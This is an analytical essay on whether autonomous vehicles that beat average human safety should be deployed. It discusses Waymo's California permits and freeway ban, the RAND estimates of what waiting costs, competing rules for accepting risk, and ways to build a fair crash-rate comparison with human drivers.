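# Is being safer than a human operator enough to justify deploying an autonomous system?

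## What is claimed and who has to decide

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task without a human controlling it or standing ready to take over at once. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind. Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, and KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports more than half a million trips a week by the company's own count. Developers usually argue that people crash, often because they are drunk, tired or distracted, and that a machine that causes less harm than they do should therefore be deployed. Critics answer that a better average is not enough, and that developers must show safety clearly, traceably and consistently. The assessor is whoever must judge the safety claim, whether that is a regulator, a city, an insurer or the developer's own safety board.

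Every safety claim about an autonomous vehicle applies only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concentrated on the two highest levels of automation. At Level 4, the driver can hand over the whole driving task, but only on defined types of road, within a speed range and in stated conditions. At Level 5, the vehicle drives itself everywhere. Robotaxis are Level 4.

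Driver assistance differs from autonomous driving, even where the car steers and brakes for long stretches, because a human has to watch the road and remains responsible. A crash rate from assisted driving therefore measures the person and the machine together, and an assessor cannot tell from it how the machine would perform alone.

### A decision in California

In California, two state agencies share the decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether autonomous vehicles may use public roads. The manufacturer's application states the operational design domain, and the DMV must conclude that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers, looking mainly at how the company will protect them.

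On 14 August 2026, staff of the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego, and its use of a new vehicle called the Ojai. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists 29 responses in support, including those from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Federation of the Blind of California and several chambers of commerce. Supporters generally cited fewer collisions and deaths, less impaired driving and easier travel for disabled people. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee protested. The agency feared that stalled cars would block streets and trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco, and wanted local governments to have a say. Staff set the protests aside without deciding whether these fears were sound. They treated local control as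 a policy question outside their remit, and the cars' ability to drive safely as a matter for the DMV, which had approved the same expansion in November 2025.

Three months later the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. Both statements can be true, because Waymo was describing the harm done and the DMV was describing a hazard that kept recurring, even after a repair. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports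 that California freeway service began in November 2025, and that Waymo paused it voluntarily in May, had a recall in June and returned to the freeways in July.

The order did not affect Waymo's service on city streets. An assessor can limit the operational design domain to the part for which the evidence holds, instead of admitting or banning the whole fleet. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that provide for such limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size.

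Who acts as assessor varies from place to place. Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that San Diego's council voted unanimously in September to ask the state for the power to decide if and how driverless cars operate there. California cities have no such power now. In Colorado, city officials told a Denver council committee that Waymo had ticked a box certifying its technology as safe and that no public official had weighed in, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. In effect, the developer was its own assessor there. Minneapolis came close to the opposite arrangement when its council voted 7–6 to require a licensed human with immediate access to the steering and brakes, but the mayor vetoed the ordinance as an indirect ban. FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* reports that an attempt to override him failed.

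### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the developers' argument runs as follows.

1. The system causes less harm per mile than the humans it replaces.
2. Its miles replace theirs.
3. Its past record predicts its future.
4. Lower total harm is what matters.
5. Therefore, deploy it.

Most public argument is about whether autonomous vehicles cause less harm per mile than human drivers. The assessor tests that claim by making a fair comparison and then working out how strong the evidence is, since few crashes over too few miles may be luck.

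The assumption that autonomous miles replace human-driven ones gets less attention, but the conclusion fails without it. Suppose that only a share *s* of the fleet's miles replaces human-driven miles, and the rest are new trips or trips that people would otherwise have made by train or bus, at a risk small enough to ignore. Total harm then falls only if the system's harm per mile is below *s* times the human figure. With *s* at 0.75, a system 20 per cent safer per mile would leave more people hurt than before. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, expects cheaper miles to increase travel and would count harm per head of population instead of per mile. A reader replied beneath the essay that extra trips are worth something to the people who take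 them, which is fair, but it changes the argument from one about saving lives to one about the value of mobility. Replacement is best tested when weighing the harm of waiting, because the number of lives lost to delay depends on how many human-driven miles the fleet would have displaced.

Predictions of an autonomous system's safety are easily invalidated because a developer can change the software driving its whole fleet overnight, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly. Koopman notes that each new vehicle, update or service area weakens the inference from past data, and the California application of 2026 included both a new vehicle and new areas. A single fault can also make many cars fail together (a common-cause failure), and forecasts that treat accidents as independent leave out this risk. Since mileage can't provide all the support needed, the assessor has to look for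 the rest in the safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and later in monitoring of the system in service.

The remaining premise is a value judgment that only total harm counts, which someone can reject while accepting every number in the argument. Three of the assessor's tasks relate to this premise: checking who bears the remaining risk, checking for failures that a careful human would have avoided, and setting how much safer the system must be.

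### The case against relying on the average

The fullest statement of the opposing view comes from Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*; William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. They ask the reader to imagine that automated vehicles halve road deaths, but that every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. The outcome is deliberately far-fetched. Its purpose is to show that a total can improve while its contents become intolerable, and it needs only one such case to succeed. They conclude that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet six conditions at the same time:

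- a positive risk balance, meaning no more harm than human drivers cause, measured against a baseline with like operating conditions and like vehicle safety features;
- as little transfer of risk as possible, and no net transfer onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups;
- vanishingly few instances of driving that would count as negligent in a human, together with competent defensive driving;
- conformance to the industry's own consensus safety standards;
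- no unreasonable risk in any particular behaviour, or mitigation of each risk as far as is reasonably practicable;
- attention to ethics and equity, including transparency, accountability and a refusal to make test drivers or customers take the blame for the machine's defects.

The argument depends on the word "all". Koopman's later essay borrows the idea of satisficing from Herbert Simon: a design has to meet every threshold, and exceeding one does not make up for missing another. He rejects even a weighted score that would give pedestrians or children extra points, because any single score lets gains in one group's safety offset losses in another's. He also writes that once a system is safer than the human average, waiting for a still better average is no reason to hold it back, so he is not demanding perfection.

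A good part of this argument rests on predictions about the public. Koopman and Widen often say that people are unlikely to accept a given outcome, but predicting that people will reject a technology does not show that they would be right to. Two of the conditions do not depend on such predictions. Those who bear a transferred risk may not be those who benefit from the lower total risk, and a court judges a driver's act on the facts of the case, whatever the driver's record. Koopman also concedes in a note that acceptance may begin with systems that save somewhat fewer lives while meeting the other constraints. Someone who would judge systems by average safety can fairly ask how many fewer. That depends on how hard the constraints are to satisfy. Insisting that a developer fix a pattern of failures does little harm if the fix takes a few weeks or the developer can avoid the failures by staying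 off the freeway, but it may lead to a great many deaths if the fix takes years.

### Two theses

Critics tend to conflate two claims that an assessor should keep separate. The first is that an autonomous system may be safer on average than a human operator, yet that may not be enough to justify deploying it. The second is that people may infer that the system is safer on average when no one has shown it.

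The school-bus example supports the claim that beating the average human driver is not enough, but it has no bearing on whether anyone has shown that computer drivers do so. On that second question, Koopman and Widen describe what they call a risk subsidy. A fleet could have 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking that older cars lack, even if switching on the computer driver made the same car slightly less safe. Comparing the fleet with all cars on the road would not reveal that the computer driver contributed nothing to the gain. Deaths are also rare, which makes comparison harder. Koopman and Widen cite American figures of about one per 74 million miles. In 2026, Koopman still held that no company had enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about fatalities.

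The two theses need different answers. More miles and a better baseline could settle whether autonomous systems are safer on average. If they are, a critic who objected only to the lack of proof would have to concede. No amount of mileage will persuade someone who objects to how the remaining harm is distributed. Developers are therefore replying to the wrong claim when they answer the insufficiency thesis with crash statistics, as are critics who answer good statistics with a video of one bad manoeuvre.

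### What the three adverbs demand

A clear safety claim specifies which harm, which humans, which conditions and how much uncertainty. "Safer than a human" specifies none of them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a worked example from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards caused by the limits of a system's design rather than by a broken part. In the example, an emergency brake fires for no reason. The benchmark is the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, *B* = *M*/*A*, where *M* is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. False braking must be no more frequent than those collisions, and developers can add a safety factor to make the limit stricter. Because the benchmark is explicit, readers can raise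 specific objections to it, such as that most false braking causes no crash.

*Traceably* means that an outsider can follow each safety claim back to the hazard it addresses and the evidence behind it. For a specific legal requirement, according to Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, this involves a complete table of the tests for that requirement, a pass or fail for each, and an account of how the developer chose the tests. Without that account, passes may show only that the developer picked easy tests.

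*Consistently* means that the claim should hold across the whole operational design domain, for every group of road users, and from one software version to the next. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish macroscopic risk, the average that a technology imposes on society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario. A fleet can have a low macroscopic risk and still do badly at construction zones for months. Consistency allows some failures, but not repeated failures in a known kind of situation.

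### Positive risk balance and its rivals

The phrase "positive risk balance" goes back to the German commission. Under its rule 2, licensing automated driving systems "is not justifiable unless it promises" at least some reduction in the harm that human drivers cause. This makes lower harm necessary for a licence but not sufficient, and the same rule puts the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations. The rule requires only a promised reduction and doesn't specify how good the evidence for it must be. Rule 3 is more favourable to developers, since technologically unavoidable residual risks do not count against introduction if the balance is fundamentally positive, but it also calls for official licensing and monitoring. Rule 6 adds only that introducing such systems "may be" socially and ethically mandated. Alexander Dobrindt, the minister who had appointed the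 commission, went further in public. In the summary that The Next Web (2017) reported, automated driving is necessary if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers, which turns a minimum for permission into a duty to deploy.

Betschinske and colleagues list several other rules for accepting risk that ISO 21448 allows. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with established systems of a similar kind, so a driverless shuttle might have to be as safe as an existing tram rather than the average motorist. Minimum endogenous mortality takes the death rate from natural causes in the age group where that rate is lowest and lets a new technology add only a small amount to it, regardless of how well humans drive. "As low as reasonably practicable", the main British criterion, requires the developer to keep reducing risk until further measures would be out of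 proportion to the gain, so a system ten times safer than people would fail if its maker had left a cheap repair undone. Absence of unreasonable risk, which Koopman and Widen describe as the prevailing criterion in the United States and the European Union, requires that no remaining risk be unacceptable by society's standards. The American version weighs the product's usefulness, the exposure, the severity and likelihood of harm, and whether a better design was feasible.

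In practice, American regulators apply absence of unreasonable risk to one behaviour or defect at a time, usually through recalls, so a vehicle can meet that standard and fail positive risk balance, or the reverse. California's permit test refers to unreasonable risk, so the DMV could close the freeways to Waymo without disputing the company's average safety figures. Koopman illustrates the opposite case with a city where every car drives like a typical licensed 18-year-old. Regulators would have no particular defect to recall, but the roads could be more dangerous than they are today.

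## Weighing the cost of waiting

The case for early deployment starts with the harm that human drivers already do. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and 5.1 million crash injuries needed medical attention in 2023, according to an open letter from clinicians published in May 2026 on Doximity, a professional network for doctors. If an assessor holds back a safer system that is ready, some people will suffer injuries it would have prevented. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that Mark Rosekind, then the chief federal road safety regulator, asked in 2016 how many lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars.

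Refusing a permit therefore also harms people, although nobody can name them. It is easy to overstate how many of them die. Waymo's cars had covered about 127 million driverless miles when Zipper (2026) reviewed their record in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. At the average American death rate, human drivers would have caused one or two deaths over that distance, so Waymo cannot yet have saved many lives, however well its cars drive. It may have prevented many more injuries, which are far more common than deaths. The urgency comes from how large such fleets could become, so any estimate of the harm done by waiting is a forecast.

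### RAND's estimate

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, attempted such a forecast in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared letting driverless cars go on sale once they are 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. Some people would call a car that is 90 per cent safer nearly perfect.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model that calculates deaths per year with and without driverless cars. For the future without them, the user sets how much Americans will drive and how much safer ordinary cars will become. The user then sets when driverless cars arrive, how fast they spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade old ones, and how much the technology changes the amount of travel. Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict adoption or improvement.

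Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) reports results from 500 simulated futures. Compared with the stricter rules, the 10 per cent rule could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. It saved more lives in nearly all the futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term, often by more than half a million.

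RAND compares two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, take 40 years to reach 80 per cent of all miles, and become about 90 per cent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect, and sales begin in 2040. People adopt these cars faster, so they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Part of that gap comes from assuming that cars improve faster once they are in use, so the early cars become nearly perfect five years before sales begin in the second future.

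Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" (Mozes, 2017, *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*). That is a fair description of the totals. A ranking that holds across 500 futures is more reliable than any single total, but it covers only the kinds of future that Kalra and Groves modeled. They found that waiting did about as well as deploying sooner only if the cars improved rapidly without wide deployment, which they thought implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

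### A small version of the model

A hypothetical country would have 400,000 road deaths in each of the next three decades if humans did all the driving, which is roughly the American rate. If driverless miles replace human ones, the lives saved in a decade are 400,000 × *a* × *r*, where *a* is the driverless share of miles and *r* is the fraction by which driverless cars are safer. The early policy puts the cars on sale at once, when they are 10 per cent safer, and the late policy waits ten years, until they are 90 per cent safer. The comparison assumes that engineers make the same progress under both policies, so it excludes any faster learning from early sales.

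| Decade | Early: share of miles | Early: safer by | Early: lives saved | Late: share of miles | Late: safer by | Late: lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 4,000 | 0% | – | 0 |
| Second | 40% | 90% | 144,000 | 10% | 90% | 36,000 |
| Third | 70% | 90% | 252,000 | 40% | 90% | 144,000 |
| Total | | | 400,000 | | | 180,000 |

The early policy saves 220,000 more lives, only 4,000 of them in the first decade. Nearly all of the advantage comes from earlier adoption, since new cars take decades to spread and the early policy puts them on the road ten years sooner.

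The number of lives lost to a month's delay depends on whether the fleet later catches up. If the launch is late but the fleet catches up, about 33 lives are lost, one month's share of the first decade's 4,000. If the whole rollout shifts back by a month, the country loses a month of the mature fleet's savings at the end of the period, or 2,100 lives. Advocates who quote large monthly figures are assuming that the whole rollout shifts. A long statewide ban might cause that, but a few weeks' pause to repair software probably would not.

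Suppose instead, with the other assumptions unchanged, that an early crash causes so much public anger that the government takes the cars off the road for the whole second decade, and that they return in the third with 10 per cent of miles. The early policy then saves 4,000 + 0 + 36,000 = 40,000 lives, 140,000 fewer than waiting. If *p* is the chance of such a backlash, and waiting removes that chance altogether, early deployment saves 400,000 − 360,000*p* lives on average. This is more than waiting saves if *p* is below about 61 per cent.

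Kalra raised the same danger, telling RAND that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She said the right threshold probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", so anyone who cites her study as a reason to deploy at the first sign of an advantage goes further than she did. How large a margin the public wants is a separate question, but it is relevant to the threshold the assessor sets.

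### From permission to prohibition

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University, draw a more radical conclusion from the same concern with road deaths. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), they argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while the cars are less safe than human drivers, and that it should be illegal for people to drive once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do.

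Their argument depends on who bears the risk. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who have not agreed to it. The public tolerates some danger from traffic because people need to travel, but resents any danger beyond that, which is why laws against drunk driving have strong support. Once a car can make the journey more safely by itself, a sober person who takes the wheel adds a risk that the journey does not require, as a drunk driver does today.

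Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law toward banning human driving. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver for choosing to drive, or a manufacturer for selling a car that lets people drive it. They accept that governments could not ban human driving overnight, since owners keep their cars for about a decade, so they expect rules for new vehicles to come first. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) also compare human driving to drunk driving, under certain conditions. They add that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would support compulsory use of autonomous vehicles.

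The comparison with drunkenness works less well for good drivers. A small number of young or reckless people cause most fatal crashes, so a machine could be safer than the average driver and more dangerous than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard recognise that someone who judges a policy by its total consequences would introduce the machine anyway, while someone who stresses obligations to each individual could object that careful drivers would be giving up some of their own safety for other people's benefit. They reply that engineers who can make a machine safer than the average driver will soon make one safer than the best driver, and that delay would risk many lives to protect a few. But if machines improve that quickly, governments lose little by waiting until they do before banning human driving. In the meantime, a driver who is safer than the machine adds no risk by driving, and banning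 her from doing so would need some other defence, such as the difficulty of testing everyone's skill.

A referee for the journal also objected that people have never demanded compulsory speed limiters, which would save many lives too. The reply was that drivers see a limiter as a restriction and a driverless car as an improvement. This may explain why voters would treat the two differently, but it does not show that they should, because a speeding driver also imposes needless risk on others.

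The half of the argument about permission currently matters more to an assessor. It makes parity with human drivers a minimum, so a car that is worse than human drivers cannot get a permit on the promise of later improvement.

### The physicians' letter

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, treat the harm from waiting as a public-health problem. "If this was a disease, we would have declared war," Slotkin said of road deaths in an interview on New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). They organised the open letter of May 2026, which 18 other clinicians initially signed. Ride AI's *Doctors for AVs*, an industry newsletter, lists former US Surgeon General Richard Carmona among them.

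The letter relies on a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had on the same streets. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) points out that Waymo's employees wrote the study using the company's data. Slotkin told Axios that neither he nor Topol is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in an autonomous vehicle company.

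Their demands are more moderate than the talk of war suggests. They want state and local governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment where the data supports it, and they criticise efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. They also want the federal government to make every developer report standardised safety data, because only Waymo now publishes the kind of data clinicians need.

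Drug companies run many of their own trials, but they have to give regulators detailed records to check. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that he lacked the raw data to judge whether Waymo's cars were safer than people. Waymo disputed this and pointed to the crash and location datasets it publishes. The compulsory reporting that the physicians requested would help to settle the disagreement. Their request also implies that assessors outside Waymo's territory have little data to use, because one company's good record is not evidence about another's cars.

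### Does early deployment speed up learning?

Kalra and Groves expect deployment to improve driving software faster, because the software learns from experience of different roads and weather, which small test fleets gather slowly. Groves told Mozes that nearly perfect vehicles "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". His argument is reasonable for rare events, which may appear only after millions of miles of driving.

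Liu told Zipper, however, that about 95 per cent of autonomous vehicle crashes and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for people. Developers could reproduce many routine situations on a test track or in simulation. A new version of the software is also not necessarily safer than the last. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could be responsible. Waymo did not address that suggestion directly, but said that every major update goes through rigorous testing.

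Fleet size also matters, because a larger fleet exposes a fault sooner but does more damage before anyone fixes it. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a week will take ten weeks on average to encounter it, and a fleet ten times larger will take one week. If the repair then takes eight weeks and the cars keep running, the small fleet will encounter the fault about 0.8 more times and the large fleet about eight more times. The danger lasts even longer if the problem returns after a repair, as Waymo's trouble with construction zones on Californian freeways did.

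An assessor can therefore accept that cars learn from driving on public roads and still refuse to let a developer expand quickly. If the developer starts with a fleet just large enough to expose its main faults, and expands it only after fixing them, the fleet gains much of the experience at a smaller risk. This slower expansion lies between the two options Kalra and Groves studied, which were selling to consumers early and selling to them late.

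### Risk imposed now for a later benefit

The small model has the uncomfortable implication that, by arithmetic alone, a country could justify putting cars on the road that are more dangerous than human drivers, as long as they improved enough later. If the early cars were 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers in their first decade, they would cause 4,000 extra deaths instead of preventing 4,000, but deploying early would still save 212,000 more lives overall than waiting.

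Opponents have long objected to being test subjects. In 2018, after a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, dozens of organisations wrote to the Senate about a pending bill on self-driving cars. Streetsblog's *Congress Can't Let Self-Driving Car Makers Treat People as Guinea Pigs* (2018) names the American Public Health Association and the Emergency Nurses Association among them, so some people who treat crash victims have favoured caution. Streetsblog's *Advocates Call On Congress to Put the Brakes On Reckless Autonomous Vehicle* (2023) reports that five years later a coalition of 22 organisations opposed exempting autonomous vehicles from federal safety rules, and that advocates argued public roads should not serve as test tracks.

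Defenders can answer that the 10 per cent rule never allows a car that is worse than a human driver. If the estimate is right, people on the road today also gain on average, so the rule doesn't accept more deaths now in exchange for greater safety later. That is a good answer to the charge that the rule sacrifices people today, but it depends on measuring the cars' safety, which is hardest at the beginning, when the fleet has driven few miles. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

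Supporters of early deployment can also point out that society lets teenagers learn on public roads. Koopman accepts the comparison but notes that the practice is tolerable because young drivers are a small part of traffic, most of them mature within a few years, and more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes. A large fleet running the same immature software would not be a small part of traffic, and it might lack the other two protections as well.

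Consent is harder to deal with. A passenger chooses to get into a robotaxi, but the pedestrian crossing in front of it has no say, and a city cannot ask everyone on the street for permission the way medical researchers ask each participant. It can still limit people's exposure to the risk and insist that the public learns from it. The 2018 letter called for a "vision test" to prove that each model could detect distant pedestrians, rules against distraction for the backup drivers in test cars, and compulsory disclosure of the data that cars record in collisions. A developer could meet all of these demands and go on testing. Where present risk is unavoidable, imposing conditions like these is fairer to the public than promising benefits by 2070.

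### Whether robotaxi miles replace human miles

The small model was based on the assumption that driverless miles replace human-driven ones. If driverless cars took over all driving, had a fraction *r* fewer crashes per mile and raised total mileage by a fraction *g*, the number of crashes would be multiplied by (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*). In Zipper's example, the cars are 20 per cent safer but increase driving by 30 per cent, so crashes rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

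Added travel could easily cancel the benefit of RAND's opening 10 per cent safety margin. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that older people, disabled people and people without licences could add up to 14 per cent to vehicle miles. With that much extra travel, cars that were 10 per cent safer would raise total crashes by nearly 3 per cent. Kalra and Groves's model does include an input for changes in travel.

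A larger safety advantage is much harder for more driving to cancel. If driverless cars cut serious crashes by 85 per cent, total driving would have to reach nearly seven times its present level before there were as many serious crashes as before. The 85 per cent figure may not hold outside the streets where Waymo has driven.

Robotaxis also drive without passengers. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven empty, which endangers other road users without transporting anyone. Ordinary taxis also drive empty, so the relevant figure is the difference between the two. Private owners might add more empty miles by sending their cars out to earn money, and people who no longer have to drive might accept longer commutes. Zipper calls more travel "a reasonable bet", but it is a forecast, as are RAND's adoption curves.

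Passengers who switch from buses and trains are a greater worry, because buses and trains are already very safe. Koopman observes that driverless cars only as safe as human drivers would still be more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit. Sparrow and Howard describe a better possibility, in which autonomous minibuses carry people to and from railway stations and make trains more attractive. Governments can use prices and planning to influence which of these happens. To find out which is happening, an assessor should ask a developer for its total and empty miles, and for surveys of how its riders would otherwise have travelled.

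### Cheaper ways to save lives

Even if driverless cars reduce deaths, other measures might reduce them sooner. Zipper lists technology that stops drivers from speeding, traffic cameras, protected cycle lanes, roundabouts, narrower traffic lanes, limits on oversized cars, and more buses and trains. He reports that Helsinki and Oslo, neither of which had robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying in traffic. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher charges for cars and stricter enforcement.

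The small model supports Zipper on how quickly each approach would save lives. In the first decade, driverless cars save only 4,000 lives because they drive few of the miles and are only slightly safer. Street and speed measures that cut all road deaths by 5 per cent would save 20,000 in the same period. By the third decade the driverless fleet saves more, preventing 252,000 deaths. Some of Zipper's alternatives are slow too. A city can lower a speed limit in months, but speed-limiting equipment that comes only with new cars would take many years to spread, as driverless technology would.

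The physicians answer that driverless cars are "not a replacement" for better infrastructure, speed enforcement, action against impaired driving or public transport. Zipper agrees that a government can pursue several measures at once, but he fears that officials will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular changes to streets. His concern is a reason for a city to go ahead with its cycle lanes, but it justifies refusing a robotaxi permit only if robotaxis and street improvements compete for the same money, road space or political effort. Private companies pay for most of the robotaxis. Where a city does make its streets safer, human drivers kill fewer people, so each year without driverless cars results in fewer avoidable deaths.

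## Building a fair comparison with human drivers

A crash comparison needs crash counts and miles driven for both the driverless fleet and human drivers. The choice of which human drivers, roads, vehicles and crashes to count can change the result severalfold. Researchers have set out good practice in the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the checklist's central requirement is that crashes and mileage should match in geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain. Collecting more miles does not correct a mismatch in these factors.

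The checklist also recommends counting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves a fleet's crash rate, while the same gain from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

Fifteen people wrote the checklist, including researchers behind Waymo's safety studies and two from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Waymo and the IIHS both cite the checklist, yet their figures for how often human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes differ by a factor of five.

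### Which humans

Both compare driverless cars with everyone who drives in the same places, including people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. This shows how road safety changes if robotaxis take over some of the driving, but not how a robotaxi compares with a sober, attentive driver. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), calls both legitimate research questions.

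The crash rate of sober drivers is hard to calculate because it requires their mileage as well as their crashes, and nobody measures how many miles people drive drunk. If impaired drivers cover a share *m* of all miles and have a share *c* of all crashes, the rate for everyone else is the overall rate × (1 − *c*)/(1 − *m*). Suppose, using invented figures, that impaired drivers cover 2 per cent of miles and have 20 per cent of crashes. The sober rate is then 82 per cent of the overall rate. A robotaxi 10 per cent safer than the average driver would be more dangerous than the average sober driver, while one 80 per cent safer than average would still be about 75 per cent safer than the sober driver. The choice of which human drivers to compare against therefore matters most when the claimed advantage is small.

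Robotaxis could also be compared with professional drivers, since a robotaxi replaces a taxi or Uber driver more directly than it replaces a commuter. Waymo says no public data give both crashes and miles for these drivers across the range of outcomes it tracks. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made an early attempt at this comparison in San Francisco, using Uber's figures from the state utilities commission and a second set of ride-hail figures from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles to the commission.

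### A simulated careful driver

Nobody can count the miles driven by attentive drivers, so Waymo simulates an attentive driver. It calls its older model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Engineers run this model and Waymo's software through the same simulated emergency and see which of them avoids the crash. Hawkins, a transport journalist, described the model as "hyper-attentive" and reported that Waymo's software did better.

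In June 2026 Waymo and the Dutch university TU Delft published a replacement benchmark in the journal *Nature Communications*. It uses active inference, a theory in which a driver constantly imagines possible futures and acts to reach the safest and most predictable one (*Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*, 2026). Waymo is sharing the research code under a non-commercial licence, according to BriefsFinance's *Waymo Built A New Model To Compare Its Robotaxis To Humans* (2026), so other researchers can examine it.

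Such a model sets a higher standard than the average driver, but it tests only how a driver responds once a conflict has begun. It cannot produce a crash rate because it leaves out how often each driver gets into conflicts, many of which careful people avoid by slowing down early. The result also depends on which emergencies the developer simulates and how quickly it lets the virtual human react.

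It also matters which driver the software replaces. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because replacing a driver who was speeding or drunk often removes the cause of the crash, and most sober people would avoid those crashes too.

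### Which roads

Risk varies greatly by road. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the state's turnpike. Waymo and the IIHS leave freeways out of their comparisons because Waymo's driverless cars had done little or no driving there. Neither comparison can therefore support a claim about the Californian freeway service that the DMV stopped.

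Crash rates also vary within a city, and a taxi fleet drives where its customers are. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, the benchmark should be 4.8. If the fleet has three crashes per million miles, its rate is slightly higher than the citywide human rate but more than a third lower than the weighted one.

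The effect on Waymo's results is smaller than in that example. Weighting raised the benchmark for injury crashes across its cities by 29 per cent, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, on data to July 2024, according to Waymo's release notes (2025).

Some mismatches remain. Human mileage data come as yearly averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison slightly understates their safety. Speed probably has the opposite effect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8 per cent of human crashes, so a much larger share of the human crashes happened on faster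 roads, where injuries tend to be worse.

### Which vehicles

Robotaxis are fairly new cars, while the average human in an example from Koopman and Widen drives a 12-year-old car with outdated safety features. Koopman and Widen warn that this gap can produce a "risk subsidy", in which newer safety equipment offsets risk added by the automation. They cite research by Goodall, who estimated that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11 per cent more often with it on than off, even though their cars still compared well with the national fleet.

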